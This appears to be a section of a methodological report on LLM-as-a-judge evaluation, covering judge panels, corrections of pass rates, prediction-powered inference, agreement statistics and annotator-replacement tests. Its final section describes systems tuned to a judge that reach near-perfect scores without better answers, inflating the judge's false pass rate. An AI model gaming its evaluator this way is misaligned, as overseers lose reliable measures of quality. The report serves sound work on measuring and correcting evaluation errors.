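Panels became popular after a 2024 study found that several varied models together outperformed one large judge. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) builds on that result by combining a panel with claim checking. For each expert-written fact, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on whether the answer contains it, and the majority decides.

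Kohli measured how much independent information a panel provides:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, a task close to checking groundedness. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the judges had erred independently. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

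Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences they disagreed on. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings, though that would not explain why the panel did worse than its best member.

Better judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between pairs of answers. The models' errors correlated at 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, little better than the 92% average for the individual judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the majority did worse than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%.

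Adding weaker judges increased the number of effective votes but did not reliably improve the verdicts. On the first dataset, a mixed panel of 11 judges had 3.8 effective votes, but its accuracy of 91.5% was lower than that of the three strong judges alone. On the safety data, the panel was more accurate than those three judges, at 71.3%.

Shared errors can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. Counting ten judges' votes on each question as ten independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, this produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each question counted once.

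Choosing judges for each answer can help. In December 2025, *Who Judges the Judge?* introduced Jury-on-Demand, which learns from human grades when each of ten judges tends to be reliable. It considers features such as an answer's length, complexity and topic, selects the judges most likely to agree with people, and gives the more reliable ones more weight. For the groundedness of retrieval-augmented answers, Kendall's tau with human grades was:

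| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, with weights learned from human grades | 0.65 |
| Best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |

The plain average was worse than the best judge, so the gain came from identifying which judges were reliable. This required human grades for training and tuning, and only part of what was learned transferred to new subjects. The jury was also less accurate on longer answers, where its members tended to be wrong on the same ones.

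Extra judges rarely change the result when the decision is easy. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), all three judges agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings, and the panel overruled each judge on at most 0.6%. A developer could first have a second judge grade a few hundred answers, then keep it only if the two judges often disagree.

### When one call is enough

A single call is sensible when a developer needs average scores for many answers and a sample of human grades shows that the judge ranks the systems correctly. It also suits short answers with only one or two facts to check. For relevance, the evidence gives little reason to prefer RAGAS's generated questions over a single call if the judge is strong.

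To grade completeness, the developer can keep the single call but tell the judge to list the facts in the reference before deciding. On ASQA, this used 28% to 29% more tokens than grading without a list and made the judges 12 to 21 points more accurate.

Claim checking is more useful for long answers in which one wrong dose or date matters and someone will correct the error. To limit the cost, a developer can grade every answer with one call, then check the claims in low-graded answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential for finding errors in answers that the single call wrongly passed.

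The alternatives are worth using only if they beat the single call on the developer's own human-graded answers. A 4-point advantage on 100 answers is a difference of only four answers, which is too few to justify a slower system.

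## Checking a judge against human grades and correcting its averages

With a sample of human grades, a developer can measure how often a judge makes each kind of mistake and correct its average scores accordingly. The correction makes the averages more trustworthy but does not make individual grades more reliable.

### Why averages can match when single grades do not

A judge's average is right whenever its errors in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the judge failed 8 good answers and passed 7 bad ones. These errors nearly cancel in the average, but all 15 lower kappa.

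The same thing happened with JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people and GPT-5.4 grade its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge's prompt included three graded examples, so it was not strictly zero-shot. A filter blocked four of the questions before retrieval, which left 39 answers to grade for groundedness.

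| | Human average | Judge's average | Same grade | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 28 of 39 | 0.400 | 0.87 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 18 of 43 | 0.144 | 0.60 |

The judge's average groundedness grade differed from the human average by only 0.035, but the judge agreed with people far less than they agreed with each other. On correctness, the judge also gave higher grades than people did on average, and its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was barely above chance.

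A judge's errors may cancel out in one system's average but not in another's. The judge in the example of 100 answers passes 91% of good answers and 58% of bad ones. If only half of a system's answers were good, the same judge would pass about 75% of all the system's answers.

JAMN Bot runs on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B. When Farinas and colleagues tested the uncompressed model, the human correctness average rose by 0.19, from 1.240 to 1.434. The judge's average was 1.481 over three runs, only 0.04 higher than before. A university that relied on the judge would have concluded that compression had almost no effect on correctness. The true size of the effect is uncertain because the two versions ran on different software and the test had only 43 questions, but the judge missed most of the difference that people saw.

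### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If a judge marks answers only as pass or fail, a developer can work back from its pass rate to the share of answers that are good. *Good* here means that people would pass the answer. The true pass rate is the share of good answers the judge passes, and the false pass rate is the share of bad answers it passes. Its overall pass rate combines the two:

observed pass rate = true rate × true pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate

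Here the true rate is the share of answers that are good. Solving for it gives:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The formula works only if the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. If the judge passes both at the same rate, its verdicts contain no information about quality and the formula divides by zero.

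The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers from either of two systems but is fooled more often by system A's bad answers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 78% |
| True pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| False pass rate | 30% | 15% |
| Calculation | (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) | (0.78 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) |
| Corrected rate | 83.3% | 84.0% |

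Out of 1,000 answers, system A has 167 bad ones, of which the judge passes 50, while system B has 160, of which the judge passes 24. The judge might pass more of system A's bad answers because they are longer, or because system A shares a model family with the judge.

The reversal depends on measuring the false pass rate separately for each system. If the developer used A's 30% for both, B's corrected rate would be 80% and A's lead would grow from 2 points to 3.3. A shared correction cannot change the order of two systems, because it applies the same increasing linear function to both scores.

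### When the correction makes a comparison worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much damage shared error rates can do. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with a known answer key, and Mistral Large judged the answers. On biology, the judge passed Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen:

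| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

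On mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, the judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly. Correcting both models' averages with the same error rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no clear difference between error rates in a small sample therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for both models.

The correction also fails when a weak judge finds nothing wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that evaluated transaction agents, recognised only about one in five known patterns of failure, and reported no failures in one batch. If such a judge catches 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 2% implies a true rate of 10%. A reported rate of zero stays at zero after the correction, even though the judge would have an 11% chance of missing every failure in a batch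 that contains ten.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating false passes from false failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general, including astronomy and genomics. For a judge, the basic calculation is:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

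Suppose a judge gives 5,000 answers an average groundedness score of 74 out of 100. People grade a random 200 of them and give an average of 65, while the judge's average for the same 200 is 72. The judge's scores were 7 points too high on average in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 answers is 74 minus 7, or 67. Unlike the pass-rate formula, this correction works on any numerical scale.

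The method makes no assumptions about how the judge makes its errors, and a more accurate judge produces a narrower confidence interval. But a poor judge can add more noise than information. A refined version, PPI++, therefore adjusts how much the judge's grades count:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, which gives 67 in the example. With λ = 0.5 it gives 66, and with λ = 0 it gives the human average, 65, without using the judge's grades. Software chooses the λ that should make the interval narrowest, so a nearly useless judge gets a weight close to zero.

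Prediction-powered inference needs a human-graded sample that represents the answers being measured. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method becomes biased if the share of good answers changes after people grade the sample. For example, a judge might pass 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. When 75% of a system's answers are good, the judge also passes 75%, so the sample shows no average error. If an update reduces the share of good answers to 50%, the judge passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference with the old sample also gives 60%, while the error-rate formula correctly gives 50%.

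The error-rate formula is better here only if the judge's two error rates have stayed the same, and an update that changes how the system writes could easily change them. Grading a new sample after a major update is safer than using either method with old grades.

### Confidence intervals for a corrected average

A confidence interval for a corrected average has to include the uncertainty from both the limited number of answers the judge graded and the limited number people graded. An interval that ignores the uncertainty from the human grades can be far too narrow, because having the judge grade thousands more answers doesn't make the estimates of its error rates more precise.

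Lee and colleagues give a formula for the error-rate correction, and resampling is a common alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used resampling to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. On the human-graded pairs, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of papers and new plausible error rates, to see how much the result varied. None of the graded pairs came from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs.

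### How many human grades are needed

The number depends on the method as well as the precision required. The table applies Lee and colleagues' formula, and Fiedler's formula for the best λ, to system B above. It shows roughly how many human grades would give a 95% interval of ±5 points around B's rate of 84%, if the judge could grade unlimited answers:

| Method | Human grades needed |
|---|---|
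| Error-rate correction, equal numbers of good and bad answers | 365 |
| Error-rate correction, random sample | 260 |
| Human grades alone, random sample | 210 |
| PPI++, random sample | 115 |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many grades. With 200 human grades for each system, even PPI++ would leave an uncertainty of about 4 points on each corrected rate. System B's 0.7-point lead over system A would therefore be too small to show that B is better, and the developer should treat the two as tied.

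The error-rate correction can do worse than using the human grades alone, because it uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the share of good answers. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time before the correction can beat human grades alone. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. Many working systems exceed 83%.

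None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons met this standard, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another set of comparisons. The correction can also be worthwhile over time if the error rates are stable, because a developer can then reuse them for many batches without new human grades.

Grades from a weak judge add little, even in large numbers. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) combined 200 trusted grades of retrieval-augmented answers with 5,000 from GPT-4o-mini, using a statistical model that allowed for the judge's errors. Adding the judge's grades narrowed the interval for the share of correct answers only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points. About 35 more trusted grades would have had the same effect.

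The judge's false pass rate was 32% to 43%, depending on which model wrote the answers, but the trusted grades required an exact match with a reference answer, so some of these passes may have been correct answers in different words. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also an old, small model, and a stronger one should add more.

A much smaller sample can reveal a badly designed instruction. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant that answers technical questions at a government agency but can't carry out repairs. Its judge compared each answer with what a human operator had done and marked 60% of the answers as containing invented material. A human check of 20 verdicts showed that the judge was penalising the assistant for proposing a fix instead of making it. Twenty grades are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough to stop the evaluation and rewrite the instruction. The agency now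 bases decisions on averages, and a person must confirm any single verdict before it leads to a change in the documents.

Developers in some fields can start with existing human grades. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) provides 6,853 physician verdicts on whether answers about maternal, child and reproductive health meet particular criteria. A developer can use them to reject poor judges before paying for new grading. The chosen judge may still have different error rates on the developer's own system, so the final correction needs human grades of that system's answers.

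### Agreement statistics when most answers are good

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how kappa and other statistics behave when one grade dominates. At Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, they compared six judges with human graders on a scale from 1 to 4, using a set of 117 legal queries. These are the results for three of the judges:

| Judge | Same grade | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Spearman correlation |
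|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The same GPT-4o grades look poor by kappa and good by AC2. Much of that gap comes from how the measures handle near misses rather than from an uneven mix of grades. This version of kappa counts a 3 instead of a 4 as a complete miss, while alpha and AC2 give partial credit. Llama 2 matched the human grade on only about a quarter of the items but put them in nearly the same order as GPT-4o did, so it may have graded consistently too high or consistently too low.

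Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 when one grade dominates, together with a rank correlation. AC2 assumes less agreement by chance in such cases, so it stays higher than kappa. With only two grades, chance agreement is:

chance agreement = 2 × s × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of "good" grades, averaged over the two raters. For the earlier example of 100 answers, s is 0.875, chance agreement is 0.22 and AC2 is 0.81, while kappa is 0.31.

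AC2 can be misleadingly high if the judge's job is to catch bad answers. A program that marked all 100 answers "good" would get an AC2 of 0.86, higher than the real judge's score, even though its kappa would be 0.

The true and false pass rates avoid this problem. They differ by 33 points for the judge in the example and not at all for the program that passes everything. Fiedler recommends reporting these rates with confidence intervals, and a developer also needs them for the error-rate correction. If bad answers are rare, a random sample may contain too few to measure the false pass rate well. For example, a sample of 200 answers from system B would include only about 32 bad ones, leaving the false pass rate uncertain by roughly 12 points either way.

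### Tests of whether a judge may replace an annotator

None of these statistics has a natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a pass-or-fail test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Like the test of law exam graders described earlier, it leaves out one annotator at a time and compares the judge with that person. The judge gets a small allowance because its grades are cheaper, and it passes if a statistical test favours it against at least half of the annotators. The method requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

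On nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four types of prompt.

This test needs the same annotators to grade all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. Its software repeatedly draws a random set of items with, for example, three human grades each, replaces one grade per item with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the grades changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If people reach an alpha of 0.80, their disagreement is 0.20, so disagreement with the judge included may be at most 0.22.

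In tests on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. With the best of five prompts for each combination, 95 passed, though some of the extra passes may be luck, since each judge had several attempts. About 100 items were often enough.

The JAMN Bot judge would almost certainly fail. If it agreed with each rater about as well as with their combined grade, replacing one of the three raters with the judge would lower average kappa for groundedness from 0.87 to about 0.56.

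Both tests average over all the items, so a judge could pass while consistently overrating one system's answers. The tests are better suited to deciding whether a judge can take over a routine grading task than to deciding which of two closely matched systems is better.

### Each quality needs its own check

Rag4Reports, a shared task based on TREC data, tested automatic judges on how well they ranked systems that write reports with citations. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, compared several methods, two of which ranked the systems very differently. One was a single-call judge that graded relevance from 1 to 5. The other was a small classifier that checked whether cited documents supported the text. The table gives Kendall's tau with three reference rankings:

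| Method | Nugget coverage | Citation support | Official human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single relevance grade | 0.686 | 0.265 | Not submitted |
| Citation classifier | 0.245 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| Length of the report | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |

The single grade was the best of all the methods at ranking systems by nugget coverage, but it was only slightly better than counting characters at ranking them by citation support. Validating it on coverage would have given a developer no reason to trust it on citation support. Different students built the methods with different models, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the type of grade or the model mattered more.

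The first two columns are also weaker evidence than the third. Their reference rankings came mainly from another automatic judge, with very few human grades, so a high tau may partly reflect preferences that the two models share.

### When developers tune a system to its judge

The circularity objection is that a judge's scores lose their meaning once developers use them to improve the system being judged. Developers keep any change that raises the score, whether or not it makes the answers better. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that the problem exists even without deliberate tuning, because a judge that shares training data or biases with the system can reward familiar style instead of useful content.

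*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that systems tuned to a judge can reach nearly perfect scores without necessarily giving better answers.

Tuning can also undermine the corrections described above. Suppose it raises the judge's false pass rate for system A from 30% to 90% and changes nothing else. The judge now passes 90% of A's answers, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 100%, although the true rate is still 83.3%.

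Some of the gains may be real, however. Dietz and colleagues note that building evaluation methods into a system can improve it, and cite an earlier experiment in which human assessors confirmed the improvement. A rising score is therefore a reason to have people check the answers rather than dismiss the change.

Developers can also make it harder to tune a system to the judge. Dietz and colleagues recommend using a variety of evaluation methods and blind evaluation, in which the people building a system don't know the details of the test. The results on panels suggest that a second judge helps less if it shares the first one's preferences.

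Dietz's solution is to have people decide what a good answer must contain and use the model only to check whether each answer contains it. The model then doesn't set the standard, but its checks can still be inaccurate. In the 2025 TREC track, the model gave more credit than people did, even with nugget lists that assessors had edited.

The most direct reply is to collect new human grades from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts. Dietz accepts that this avoids anchoring but warns that giving a long answer one overall score is hard, and that graders tire and change their standards as they work. Narrow questions, such as whether the context supports a particular sentence, should reduce that problem.

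New human grades are especially useful after tuning, because they measure the false pass rate, which the tuning may have changed. Grading 100 randomly chosen answers would measure a pass rate near 84% to within about 7 points. That is too imprecise to confirm a small improvement, but precise enough to cast serious doubt on a corrected rate of 100%.
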